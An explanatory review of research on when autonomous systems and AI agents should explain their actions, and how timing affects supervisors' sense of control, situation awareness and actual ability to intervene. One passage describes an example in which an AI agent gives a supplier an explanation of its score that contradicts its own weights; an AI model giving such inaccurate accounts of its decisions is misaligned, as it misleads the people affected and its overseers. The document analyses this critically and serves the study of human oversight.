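# When an autonomous system should explain itself: before, during or after a task, and what the timing does to a supervisor's sense of control

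## What explanation timing, sense of control and situation awareness mean

Explanation timing is the point at which an autonomous system tells a person why it takes an action, relative to the action itself. An autonomous system carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, ships with automatic collision avoidance, warehouse robots and AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools such as a browser or a code editor to work through tasks with several steps. A person usually still supervises the system, such as a driver, a ship's officer or an office worker who has delegated a chore. This supervisor can watch, stop or correct the system, or must answer for what it did.

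An AI agent might book a business trip in twelve steps, searching for flights in step 1, reserving a hotel in step 6, paying for a non-refundable flight in step 7 and filing the itinerary in step 12. It could explain its whole plan before it starts, report what it is doing and why at each step, or work silently and give a summary at the end. Any of these could include the sentence "only the 7:40 flight arrives before the meeting". The traveller could move the meeting if she read this in the plan, but by the time she read it in the summary, the agent would already have paid for the flight.

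### Before, during or after what?

Three computer scientists in Karlsruhe have put the timing into a formula. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, write $t_E$ for the time of the explanation and $t_X$ for the time of the thing it explains, and distinguish:

- before: $t_E < t_X$
- during: $t_E = t_X$
- after: $t_E > t_X$

The running example is a smart coffee machine. A man tries several times to order a coffee, then gives up. He gets an explanation later, in another place, when his phone tells him that the order failed because the machine was cleaning itself.

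The value of $t_X$ in the formula depends on what is being explained, which could be the whole task or any action in it. Suppose the trip agent shows a message between steps 6 and 7. The message comes before the payment if it explains step 7, after the hotel reservation if it explains step 6, and during the task if it explains the booking of the trip as a whole. (Because a whole task takes time, "equal" here means that $t_E$ falls between its start and end.) If a researcher writes only that explanations came "during", readers can't tell whether anyone could still have stopped the action in question. Researchers therefore need to state each time whether the timing is relative to a single action or the whole task.

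The common term "post-hoc" is ambiguous because an explanation can come after the system's computation but before its action. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that explains a ship's collision avoidance system to the officers who supervise it. After the system picks a course, the tool compares it with an alternative and names the objective on which the chosen course most outperforms the alternative, such as the distance at which the ship will pass another vessel. The paper calls the tool post-hoc because it produces the explanation once the planner has found its solution, but the officer reads the explanation during the voyage, before the ship turns. For supervisors, the relevant $t_E$ is when the explanation reaches them, regardless of when the software produced it.

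Researchers who classify explanations by timing mostly define it relative to the whole task and assign a purpose to each timing. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2019) argues that when a person must decide whether to accept an agent's recommendation, the explanation has to come before the task. An explanation during the task can build trust, especially when the agent has just made a mistake, while one after the task serves retrospective reports and future decisions. A legal justification can come before an act, as prevention, or after it, as accusation, and an agent may well explain itself at several of these times. *XABPs* (Fettke, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a paper on business processes that run themselves, presents a similar scheme in which explanations serve validation before execution, human oversight during it, and audit and debugging afterwards.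 Both works classify the purposes explanations should serve at each time, but neither measures whether they serve those purposes for a supervisor.

### Feeling in control, being in control and knowing what is going on

Sense of control is the supervisor's feeling of being able to direct what happens. Actual control is the ability to change the outcome, whatever the supervisor feels. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, by the psychologist James Moore (2016), gives everyday examples of people feeling control they do not have. According to a survey it cites, most buttons at pedestrian crossings in New York do nothing because timers change the lights, but people press them without noticing. In the 1960s, a sociologist who spent weeks with taxi drivers in St. Louis saw them throw dice harder when they needed a high number. People can also have more control than they feel, as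 when a traveller does not know that the agent has a working stop button. Actual control also includes the ability to correct an outcome afterwards. If the airline allows free cancellation for a day, the traveller can still change the outcome of step 7 after the payment.

Explanations could act like a crossing button. A fluent commentary on each booking step might make the traveller feel that she is directing the agent, even though nothing she says would change what it does.

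Sense of agency is a narrower notion from psychology, the feeling of performing an action and causing its effects. Moore separates it into two levels, a background feeling that is tied to the body's movements and hardly noticed, and a judgment that draws on beliefs and context. Someone alone in a room who sees an unexpected effect of his own movement may not feel that he caused it but may still conclude that he must have. A supervisor can have a strong sense of control with little sense of agency. The traveller knows that she could halt the agent at any step, but she would not say that she had filled in the payment form.

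Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of a situation, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Her 1995 account became the standard one in the study of pilots and operators. In the trip example, the traveller perceives that the agent is at step 7 and that the screen shows a fare of 420 euros. She comprehends that the fare is non-refundable, and she projects that the company will lose that money if the meeting is moved after this step. Explanations can support all three levels, but each level needs different information. Jose and colleagues, citing Endsley's later work, distinguish transparency, which covers what the system perceives and is currently doing, from explainability, which covers the objectives and decisions behind its actions. A status report alone helps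 the supervisor perceive the situation, but she must still work out what it means and what will happen next.

A person can be aware of a situation without having any control over it. A train passenger who follows the line's live map can know where the train is, why it is late and when it will arrive, but cannot change any of it.

### How researchers measure them

The simplest measure is a rating: after a trial, participants mark on a scale how much control they felt over the outcome. Sense of agency can also be measured with ratings. In a typical task, Moore explains, a person presses a key, an effect follows after a variable delay, and the person judges how far the press caused it. People judge the link to be stronger when the delay is shorter. Ratings are open to demand effects, where people answer as they think the experimenter would like, and *The Interplay Between Affective Processing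 and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* also lists hindsight bias as a weakness. Hindsight bias is a particular concern in supervision, because someone who rates her control after a trip that went well may be influenced by the outcome rather than reporting how much control she felt during the trip.

Instead of rating their sense of control, participants can estimate how much time passed between an action and its effect. When the action was voluntary, the two seem closer together than they were. Psychologists call this intentional binding and use it as an indirect sign of sense of agency, although they dispute what it measures. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) found no significant correlation between intentional binding and ratings, so they may measure different things. A result from interval estimates therefore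 cannot substitute for one from ratings, let alone for one about actual control.

Researchers measure situation awareness by freezing the task. In Endsley's technique, SAGAT, the experimenter stops a simulation at a moment the participant cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions such as where the nearest vessel is, whether it must give way and where it will be in a minute. The answers can be checked against the simulation, so the score measures what the participant knows, whereas answers to a question like "did you feel informed?" can also reflect confidence. However, the freeze interrupts the work, and the method cannot be used on a real road because traffic cannot be frozen.

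A supervisor's behaviour, meaning whether they stop the system, override it or take over, comes closest to actual control. Jose and colleagues asked four experienced marine officers to imagine supervising the ship and to accept or decline the proposed manoeuvre in four traffic scenarios each. But a supervisor who never presses stop may agree with every step or may not be looking. An experimenter can tell these apart only if the system is sometimes wrong, and must then count both missed and needless stops.

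Many studies of explanation measure trust, preference or workload instead of sense of control or situation awareness. Workload is the mental effort a task demands, often measured with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. These measures are reasonable, but they can improve when control and awareness don't. A driver can trust a car more after hearing its reasons and be no better able to stop it, and a supervisor can find a task less tiring because he has stopped following it.

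### Whether there is time to intervene

An explanation that comes before an action does not yet give the supervisor control over that action. She has to take in the message, decide, and act on the decision, and each of these takes time. The explanation allows an intervention only if

$$t_X - t_E > T_{\text{read}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}}$$

The left side is the lead time. Here $t_X$ must be the last moment at which the supervisor can still change the action, which is the final click for a payment but well before the collision for a ship, since ships turn slowly. $T_{\text{read}}$ includes the time to notice the message, and $T_{\text{act}}$ includes the time the system takes to carry out the command.

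In this example with invented numbers, the trip agent announces the non-refundable flight 40 seconds before it pays. The traveller needs 12 seconds to notice and read the message, 10 to decide that she would rather take the train, and 5 to find and press the stop button, which leaves her 13 seconds to spare. If the agent gives the same message only 20 seconds ahead, she has read everything but is still 8 seconds into her decision when the payment goes through. By the formal definition, this explanation also came before the action. A freeze at that moment might show excellent situation awareness, because she perceived what was happening, understood it and saw what would follow, but she had no actual control over step 7.

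An explanation can fail because it takes too long to read. If the agent keeps the 40 seconds but adds a comparison of six fares that takes another 30 seconds to read, the total rises from 27 to 57 seconds and the traveller is too late again. Rosenfeld and Richardson describe this conflict in online stock trading, where more detail gives the user more confidence but takes longer to read, and the price may change in the meantime.

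Designers can give the supervisor as much time as she needs by having the system send an approval request and wait for her yes or no. The system sits idle while it waits, though, and a fare it was about to book may be gone by the time she replies. Time alone is also not enough, because the stop button has to work and the message has to include any information that would make her want to press it.

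Jose and colleagues built their ship interface around this constraint. They argue that explanations work better when they concern future events, because a supervisor needs time to process an explanation before responding. Their software simulates the ship and the surrounding traffic in 5-second steps, running the planner again after each step, until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed or the predictions reach too far ahead to be reliable. If it finds a departure, it shows the officer the explanation for that future decision. The researchers chose this timing on expert opinion and for ease of implementation, and did not compare it with a later one, so their study gives a good reason to explain early but does not measure the benefit. The design also shows why lead time has an upper limit. The further ahead a system explains, the more likely it is to explain something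 that will not happen. For example, the trip agent's plan may name a flight that sells out before step 7.

### What each timing should do

The usual argument for explaining early is that it reduces uncertainty. The theory behind this argument is uncertainty reduction theory, which the communication researchers Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed in 1975 to account for first conversations between strangers. It holds that strangers look for information that lets them predict what the other person will do and explain what that person has done. A supervisor with an unfamiliar machine is in a similar position. An explanation before an action helps the supervisor predict it, while one given afterward can only help the supervisor make sense of it. Whether people treat a machine's messages as they treat a stranger's talk has to be tested by experiment.

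Announcing an action in advance might also make a supervisor feel more like its author without giving her any more ability to change it. Moore's review describes an account of the sense of agency in which people feel that they caused an action if a thought of it came shortly before, matched it, and was its only plausible cause. Experimenters have raised an illusory sense of agency by planting the thought beforehand, and an announcement also plants a thought of the coming action. Moore does not discuss explanations by machines, so applying the account to them is an inference, but it is a reason to measure the supervisor's sense of control and her actual control separately when a system announces its actions.

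Explanations given during a task probably take attention away from it. To use illustrative numbers again, if each of the twelve booking steps brings a report that takes 12 seconds to read, the traveller spends 144 seconds reading, which is 40 per cent of a six-minute task. The study with four ship's officers gives a first hint of this effect. Explanations were valuable in encounters with several vessels but could also increase workload, and Jose and colleagues suggest giving them on demand or only in certain situations. Those explanations came before the manoeuvre, but the officers still had to watch the traffic at the same time. The added workload therefore seems to depend on what else the supervisor has to watch, and reading a plan before the whole task starts may avoid most of it.

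Jang and Sundar, two communication researchers at Pennsylvania State University, argue in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) that as AI agents act more on their own, users need less routine back-and-forth and more explanation of what the agent is doing, how uncertain it is and how it coordinates its work. They propose that users should choose which explanations they see and when, and think this may be key to preserving human agency. But users may not foresee the consequences of their choice. For example, a traveller who finds the reports tiresome and asks for only a summary also gives up her chance to stop step 7.

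An explanation given after a task cannot change what the system has already done, unless the supervisor can undo it, but it can teach something useful for the next task. A summary of Monday's trip booking, for example, comes too late for that trip but in time for Thursday's. In an example from Fettke and colleagues, an AI agent scores a fictional supplier at 4.05 out of 10, below the threshold of 5.0, and then explains the score criterion by criterion. It adds that evidence of technical compliance would have raised the total to 6.3, which is impossible under the agent's own weights. Compliance counts for 25 per cent, so raising it from 3 points to a perfect 10 adds 1.75 and gives 5.80. The supplier would still have passed, but it would have learned something false about how the agent decides. Leue and colleagues want to rule out such cases through their definition of an explanation, which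 in its final version includes only provably correct information.

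## Aircraft automation that shows its intention before it acts

As autopilots take over more of the flying, pilots lose touch with its details and feel less in control. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) measured how much the sense of control declines with each task the autopilot takes over. Their experiment included no explanations. A French research group that regularly included Berberian later tried to reverse the decline by having the system give the operator information before it acted.

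### Four levels of autopilot

Thirteen people from the French aerospace lab ONERA, none with particular expertise in flying, used a simulator that had a map of the aircraft's route on one screen and an autopilot panel on another. When a second aircraft appeared on the route, the computer marked it with a red circle. To avoid it, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, set it and press a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. After a delay of 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. The participant then estimated the time between the button press and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds.

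The computer detected the conflict at all four levels of automation, which differed in who did the rest:

| Level | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | participant | participant | participant |
| 2 | computer | participant | participant |
| 3 | computer | computer | participant |
| 4 | computer | computer | computer |

Each participant completed nine trials at each level, with the levels in random order. After each block of nine, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

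With each step up in automation, the time estimates lengthened and the ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues interpreted the longer estimates as weaker intentional binding, and so as a sign of a weaker sense of agency. Setting aside other sources of variation, such as stable differences between people, the level of automation accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in time estimates (F(3,36) = 26.2) and 79 per cent in ratings (F(3,36) = 46.2). At the shortest delay, however, the level made no significant difference to the estimates. The researchers suggest that binding appears only within a certain range of delays, which depends on the task.

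Level 3 resembles an approval request, because the computer prepared everything and then waited for a keypress. Participants could still decide whether the manoeuvre went ahead, as they could at level 2, but they felt less like its cause than when they also set the heading by hand. An approval step can therefore preserve some actual control without preserving the sense of agency. The experiment did not test whether participants would have withheld the keypress if the computer had proposed a bad heading.

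The time estimates come from few participants, each of whom gave only three estimates for each combination of level and delay. In their review *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) call intentional binding a very noisy measure that needs many trials. Level 4 also had no keypress, so participants estimated the time from the green light instead. This cannot explain the whole trend, because the estimates also differed among the first three levels, which all had a keypress. Wen and colleagues also warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to give each a different score, which could have affected the ratings here because the four levels were easy to tell apart.

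### Telling the operator what the system will do, or how sure it is

*Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies* (Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, 2018) added messages to an aircraft supervision task that told operators what the system was about to do next. Two experiments tested whether the messages would make operators more willing to accept the system's behaviour and improve their control and performance. The abstract reports benefits for acceptance and performance but does not list sense of control among the results. *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) describes the same study as having also improved operators' sense of agency, but acceptance and performance are the safer findings.

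The group's next study, *Leveraging human agency to improve confidence and acceptability in human-machine interactions* (2022), used an abstract task instead of a cockpit task. Participants watched a cloud of dots, some of which drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random, and pressed an arrow key to avoid the drifting group. In some trials they chose the direction themselves. In others they had to press the key the computer had selected. The computer either displayed its confidence in the two directions numerically or showed nothing. The display explained very little, since it showed how sure the system was but not why, but participants saw it before they pressed the key.

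When the system displayed its confidence as a number, participants had a stronger sense of agency, performed better and were more confident in the decision. They also rated the system more favourably and reported putting less mental effort into control. The researchers put the average effect in this study at d = 0.4 when they planned their follow-up. This is four tenths of a standard deviation, between a conventionally small and medium effect.

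In a 2023 follow-up, Vantrepotte and colleagues used nearly the same task but varied how often the system was right. They recruited 40 people, analysed 34, and gave each 432 trials over two days. Participants estimated the delay between each keypress and the sound that followed. The researchers dropped the ratings of agency, partly because people who had just reported feeling in control might call the system acceptable to be consistent. Intentional binding was stronger when the system displayed its confidence, and only then did it vary with the system's reliability. Acceptance depended directly on reliability, so a good display may do little for a system that is often wrong. The sample was small for the expected effect size of 0.4. If that figure refers to differences within participants, a study needs about 50 people to detect the effect four times out of five.

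The 2022 study also seems to contradict the flight simulator study, because letting the computer choose was associated with a stronger sense of agency in the dot task, whereas letting it choose the heading weakened agency in the simulator. Difficulty may explain part of this difference. In the follow-up, people were right on only 55 per cent of the hard dot trials, barely better than guessing, so they had much to gain from help. Wen and colleagues describe a similar result from a difficult game in which players moved a dot and the computer ignored their wrong commands. Players reported more agency than when the computer carried out every command, even though they had less control over the dot. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, a 2021 study of continuous action, Ueda and colleagues propose that agency rises with performance at low and medium levels of automation,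 but falls once automation exceeds about 90 per cent, because people can no longer credit themselves with the good result.

### How an announced action might feel less foreign

The case for announcing actions starts from a theory of ordinary movement called the comparator model. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain uses the command it sends to her arm to predict what she will see and feel, and then compares this prediction with what happens. If the two match, the movement feels like her own. If they don't, the feeling weakens. A supervisor sends no such command when an autopilot turns the aircraft, so she lacks this source of predictions. A display could supply one:

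1. The display announces that the aircraft will turn right to avoid traffic ahead.
2. The operator expects a right turn and expects the conflict to clear.
3. The aircraft turns, and she compares what she sees with what she expected.
4. The two match, so the turn feels less foreign to her, although she did not command it.

Some experiments suggest that advance information about a movement can give people a sense of control over it even when they don't move themselves. In one that Wen and colleagues cite, an experimenter stood behind a participant and put his arms through the sleeves of the participant's smock. Participants felt some control over these arms when they heard instructions describing each movement in advance. In *On the inference of personal authorship*, Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) used a task in which a participant and a computer independently moved a square on a screen until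 the participant pressed a key to stop it. They report that priming people with a possible effect of their action increased their feeling of having caused it.

The dot experiments do not test this mechanism well. When the computer chose, participants saw its choice whether or not it displayed its confidence, so they could predict the direction equally well either way. The displayed confidence added only an estimate of how likely the choice was to be right. The sound whose delay they estimated also followed the keypress in both conditions. Step 3 therefore cannot easily explain the stronger binding. Vantrepotte and colleagues instead suggest that people use the displayed confidence to judge how much effort a decision needs, and that this effort affects their sense of agency.

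The messages in the 2018 study come closer, because operators learned from them what the system would do. But operators may perform better after such a message only because they have more time to check the manoeuvre, whether or not it feels less foreign. A better test would compare true messages, false messages and no messages, and ask operators to predict the next action. If the account is right, a false message should leave operators with a weaker sense of agency than no message, and a true one should add little to it when they can already predict the manoeuvre.

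The four steps also leave out whether the operator agrees with the plan. Wen and colleagues argue that the comparator model explains the feeling of moving one's own body better than that of controlling outside events. They suggest that a driver's sense of control in a partly automated car may depend on how the vehicle's movement compares with what the driver intended. An operator who would have turned left can predict an announced right turn and still experience it as someone else's decision. If Wen and colleagues are right, announcements should help most when the operator shares the plan or sees it early enough to change it.

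### What does intentional binding measure?

Much of this evidence consists of time estimates, and Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, in a French-language overview, themselves call the measurement of agency controversial. Critics of intentional binding argue that it reflects perceived causation. People may judge two events as closer together when they believe that one caused the other, whether or not they feel that they produced either one. Wen and colleagues partly interpret the flight simulator result this way, as evidence that automation weakens the perceived causal link between an action and its effect. If so, participants at level 3 may simply have noticed, correctly, that their keypress contributed less to the manoeuvre.

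Defenders of the measure point out that binding depends on intention. When an experimenter makes someone's finger move involuntarily, the binding disappears, even though the movement can still produce the tone. Perceived causation alone does not easily explain this, although it may still be part of what binding measures.

Berberian and colleagues also defend the measure by citing its average correlation of −0.84 with the ratings in their own experiment. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they calculated the correlation separately for each participant, across only four levels of automation. Any two quantities that change steadily from level 1 to level 4 will correlate strongly across four points. The number of tasks the computer performed, for example, would correlate just as well with both the measure and the ratings. The result is therefore compatible with Dewey and Knoblich's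 failure to find a significant correlation between the two kinds of measure.

Ratings can also be biased, but they are easier to collect outside the laboratory. Measuring intentional binding requires a delay between an action and its effect, which could make a car hard to drive. Drivers can rate their sense of control after a voice alert without any change to the steering.

### Giving an instruction and leaving the action to a computer

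The two measures can diverge widely when a person delegates. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, October 2026) reports two online experiments in which participants gave an instruction and a computer carried it out. In the first, which analysed data from 35 people, a keypress produced a beep, then a synthetic voice named a direction, and then a square moved that way. Participants either chose the direction with an arrow key or pressed the space bar to let the computer choose. They underestimated the time between keypress and beep, made no reliable error for the time between beep and voice, and overestimated the time between voice and movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to any of these estimates.

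The second experiment, with 47 people in the analysis, removed the beep and gave the movement a purpose by having a game character move left or right to win or lose 10 points. Participants underestimated the time between keypress and voice by an average of 42 milliseconds, after adjustment for the length of the interval. They overestimated the time between voice and movement by 31 milliseconds, but this was not significant (p = 0.059). Didion and colleagues conclude that people felt immediate agency over the computer's first response but none over the final outcome.

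Participants in this experiment also rated, from 0 to 4, how much they had caused the character's movement. Those ratings were mostly high when they had picked the direction and mostly low when the computer had picked it, even if its choice won them points. The time estimates, which measured intentional binding, again did not differ between the two conditions, so only the ratings reflected participants' actual control over the direction here.

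The conclusion about the final outcome needs some caution because the last interval began with the computer's voice, so the experiment did not measure whether people felt a link between their own keypress and the movement. The analysis also used the residual errors from a regression on interval length. These normally average zero across all the data, so if one interval comes out too short, another must come out too long. The safest reading is that participants judged the time before the voice as short compared with the time after it. The researchers report that the unadjusted errors in the first experiment showed a similar pattern.

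The results also bear on the prediction account, although the study was not about explanations. In the second experiment, the voice correctly announced every move 200 to 600 milliseconds before it happened, yet participants still mostly denied having caused the move when the computer had chosen the direction. The experiment had no silent condition, so the announcement may have raised their ratings a little, but perfect prediction was clearly not enough to make them feel like the cause. In the account of agency that Moore describes, people feel that they caused an action only if they see no other plausible cause, and a computer that announces its own choice is an obvious alternative.

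Didion and colleagues argue that designers who want people to take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions should make users stop and reflect, if necessary by adding some friction, rather than rely on users' immediate feelings. They caution that a simple game for points may not predict how people respond when the consequences are serious.

### When the feeling rises and the control does not

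The 2022 dot study was designed to restore some sense of agency to people working with an automated system. When the computer chose the direction, participants had to press the key it had selected, however low its displayed confidence, so any increase in their sense of agency came without an increase in their actual control. When participants chose for themselves, the displayed confidence could change what they did, so it could also improve their actual control.

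Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), from the same research group, propose in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that explanations raise operators' sense of agency and so make them more willing to accept the system. They acknowledge that the control people feel may be illusory and that creating such an illusion raises ethical questions. But they argue that even an illusion of control may still benefit safety if it keeps operators watching, because operators who have disengaged from a task are slow to notice errors and have trouble taking over in an emergency.

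This defence depends on whether the operator can correct an error once she notices it. If she has a working override and enough time to use it, a message that keeps her attentive makes her more likely to do so. Without an override, the message can only make her feel responsible for a manoeuvre she could not prevent.

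## Operators of unmanned vehicles who see explanations throughout a mission

An operator who can override a system still has to recognise when it is wrong. Researchers, many of them in military laboratories, have tried to help with displays that show what a robot or planning program is doing, and why, throughout a mission. Their experiments are the main evidence on whether explanations improve situation awareness, but almost all of them vary the amount of information rather than its timing.

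### What the display shows

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed the model behind much of this work. They call an interface transparent if it helps an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels of information, which correspond loosely to Endsley's perceiving, comprehending and projecting:

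- Level 1: the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes
- Level 2: its reasons for the action and the constraints it took into account
- Level 3: what it expects to happen, how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain these predictions are

In a harbour search, for example, level 1 might be "send the patrol boat to sector 3". Level 2 might add that the boat is faster than the available drone, and level 3 might add that the search should take 20 minutes but fog could delay it.

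Unlike Endsley's levels, which describe what a person knows, these describe what is on the screen, so an operator can look at a level 3 display without taking it in. The levels also don't have to build on each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. Leaving out the reasons would shorten reading time, but Bhaskara (2017) notes in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, that nobody had tested the idea.

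Under the model, a transparent display should lower an operator's trust when it reveals that the agent is unreliable. Chen and colleagues therefore want to see two rates go up: how often operators accept the agent's plan when it is right, and how often they reject it when it is wrong. An operator who accepts every plan would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second.

### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

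Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, measured both rates. Participants commanded a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a plan A and a second choice, plan B. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, with a different display in each block. In three of the eight missions in each block, plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

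The simplest display showed only the basic plan. The next added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct decisions per 8 missions |
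|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Bhaskara gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the size of the improvement over the simplest one. The first row is calculated from those figures. The last column combines the two rates, weighted by the five right and three wrong recommendations in each block.

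Operators who saw only the plan did little better than if they had always chosen plan A, which was correct in 5 of 8 missions. Showing them the agent's reasons improved the rates of both correct acceptance and correct rejection. Adding the uncertainty made no significant difference to correct acceptance but raised correct rejection by another 14 percentage points. Operators had therefore become better at telling good plans from bad ones, because if they had only become more suspicious of the agent, they would have rejected more of its good plans too.

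They did so without taking longer to decide, and their workload did not increase on either the questionnaire or the objective measures. Mercado and colleagues analysed two parts of a trust survey. Operators reported the same trust in how the agent analysed information with all three displays. They reported more trust in its recommendations with the fullest display than with the simplest, even though they also rejected more of its wrong ones.

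The experiment did not measure sense of control or situation awareness. Actual control was the same with all three displays, because the agent only recommended plans and the operator gave the orders. The improvement was in how well operators used that control. The displayed reasons were always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, so the results don't show how operators would cope with a misleading explanation.

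### Do operators know more?

Selkowitz and colleagues tested operators' knowledge directly in a 2016 experiment that Bhaskara describes. Participants monitored a simulated robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. Whenever the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered questions about the robot's status, its reasons and its predicted outcomes. The experiment compared four displays, which successively added the robot's reasons, then its predictions, then its uncertainty.

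Participants knew the robot's status equally well with all four displays. With the display that included predictions, they answered questions about reasons better than with the display that showed reasons alone, and questions about expected outcomes better than with either simpler display. When the display also showed uncertainty, their scores were no longer significantly better than with the simpler displays. Bhaskara sees this as a sign that too much information can overwhelm an operator. But the scores were not significantly lower than with predictions alone either, so the experiment does not show that the extra information was harmful.

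Part of the improvement also comes from the overlap between the display and the test. Participants who can see the robot's predicted outcome on the screen only have to remember it, while the others have to work it out. The result shows that people read and retained the displayed information about the robot, which is useful, but they may not have known any more about the street around it. An earlier study of such a robot, *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), found no difference between displays in situation awareness or workload.

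The wider literature is just as mixed. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 and found 17 that met their criteria. Only nine measured situation awareness, which either improved or did not change.

Three of the experiments, by Skraaning and Jamieson, used licensed operators of nuclear power plants. In one, operators reported better situation awareness when spoken messages included the reason equipment had failed than when they heard only what had failed or heard no messages. In another, the automation ran the whole plant, and extra displays showed its past and current activities. The displays did not improve situation awareness. Operators also noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked information about the plant less often,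 possibly because they were watching the automation instead.

Elsewhere, adding a purpose to a robot's message had no benefit. One version of the message gave only the cause of a turn, which was that the robot had detected an obstacle. The other version also included the purpose, avoiding a collision, which most people could presumably have inferred. An explanation can improve awareness only if it contains something the operator doesn't already know and can't easily infer.

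The results also depend on how researchers measure situation awareness. One of the experiments used both SAGAT, which pauses the task to test what people know, and SART, a questionnaire where people rate their own awareness. Transparency improved the SAGAT scores but not the SART ratings. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness instead of the awareness itself. If so, the nuclear operators' higher SART ratings are weaker evidence than higher SAGAT scores would have been.

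Workload increased in only two of the experiments and fell in some others. The reviewers conclude that transparency is promising for improving situation awareness and performance, without adding workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it and can step in. The evidence was weaker for people who only monitored. The reviewers counted which experiments found an effect but did not pool estimates of its size, and some of the experiments with no effect may have been too small to detect one. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts.

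Later experiments are somewhat more favourable. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, asked people to work with several autonomous systems at once and found that higher transparency went with better situation awareness and lower workload. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, asked 34 expert nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous collision avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected situation awareness and performance but not workload.

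More detail does not always help. Wright and colleagues had participants guide a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave its reason, such as dense fog in the area. This benefit disappeared when the agent also showed how long ago it had received that information. Wright and colleagues thought this detail had made the situation more ambiguous, even though it should help someone judge whether to rely on the information. Operators may also dislike information that helps them. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), Stowers and colleagues found that showing uncertainty improved performance but seemed to make an interface less usable.

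### More information is not the same as earlier information

All 17 experiments in the 2022 review compared a display with less information to one with more, so they don't show what would have happened if operators had received the same information at a different time. Rosenfeld and Richardson treat when to explain and what to explain as separate questions, and the transparency experiments were mostly about what to explain.

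Mercado's operators saw the warning about fog together with the recommendation, during the mission but before the vehicles acted. A warning at this point helped people reject bad plans, but the experiment did not test whether they would have done better if they had seen it ten minutes earlier, when they could have asked for a weather report, or whether they would have forgotten it by the time they had to choose. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the timing of the warning and keep its wording the same.

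Timing is even harder to study when explanations stay on screen. Two operators may read the same explanation a minute apart, one before the robot turns and the other after. The experimenter needs eye-tracking to know when each of them read it.

More information can still slow operators down, because they need time to read it. In a 2015 route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included reasons than when it showed only basic information. However, the operators in Mercado's study took no longer when they had more information.

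### Explaining a plan in parts

Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues at Arizona State University did vary the timing. In *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), they argue that a robot with a complex plan should explain it in parts during the task, because explaining everything at the start gives a person too much to take in at once.

In their approach, a person finds a robot's plan puzzling when her model of the task differs from the robot's, so that she expects it to do something else. An explanation supplies the missing facts. Suppose a rover plans to recharge, drive to a crater, calibrate its drill and then drill. Its supervisor believes that the battery is full enough for the trip and that the drill is ready, so she expects it to drive off and drill. The rover could tell her both facts before it starts, or it could proceed as follows:

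1. It compares its plan with the one she expects and finds that they first differ at step 1.
2. Before step 1, it tells her that the drive needs a full battery.
3. She now expects it to recharge, drive and drill, so the plans next differ at step 3.
4. Before step 3, it tells her that the drive puts the drill out of calibration.

The most demanding of the group's three methods requires the person's expectations to match everything the robot has already done. If the robot gives part $k$ of the explanation just before step $t_k$, then

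$$\text{Prefix}(\pi^R, t_k - 1) = \text{Prefix}(\pi^H_{k-1}, t_k - 1)$$

Here $\pi^R$ is the robot's plan, $\pi^H_{k-1}$ is the plan the person expects after the first $k-1$ parts of the explanation, and $\text{Prefix}(\pi, t)$ is the first $t$ steps of a plan. In the example, the second part comes before step 3, and by then the first two steps she expects match the robot's plan.

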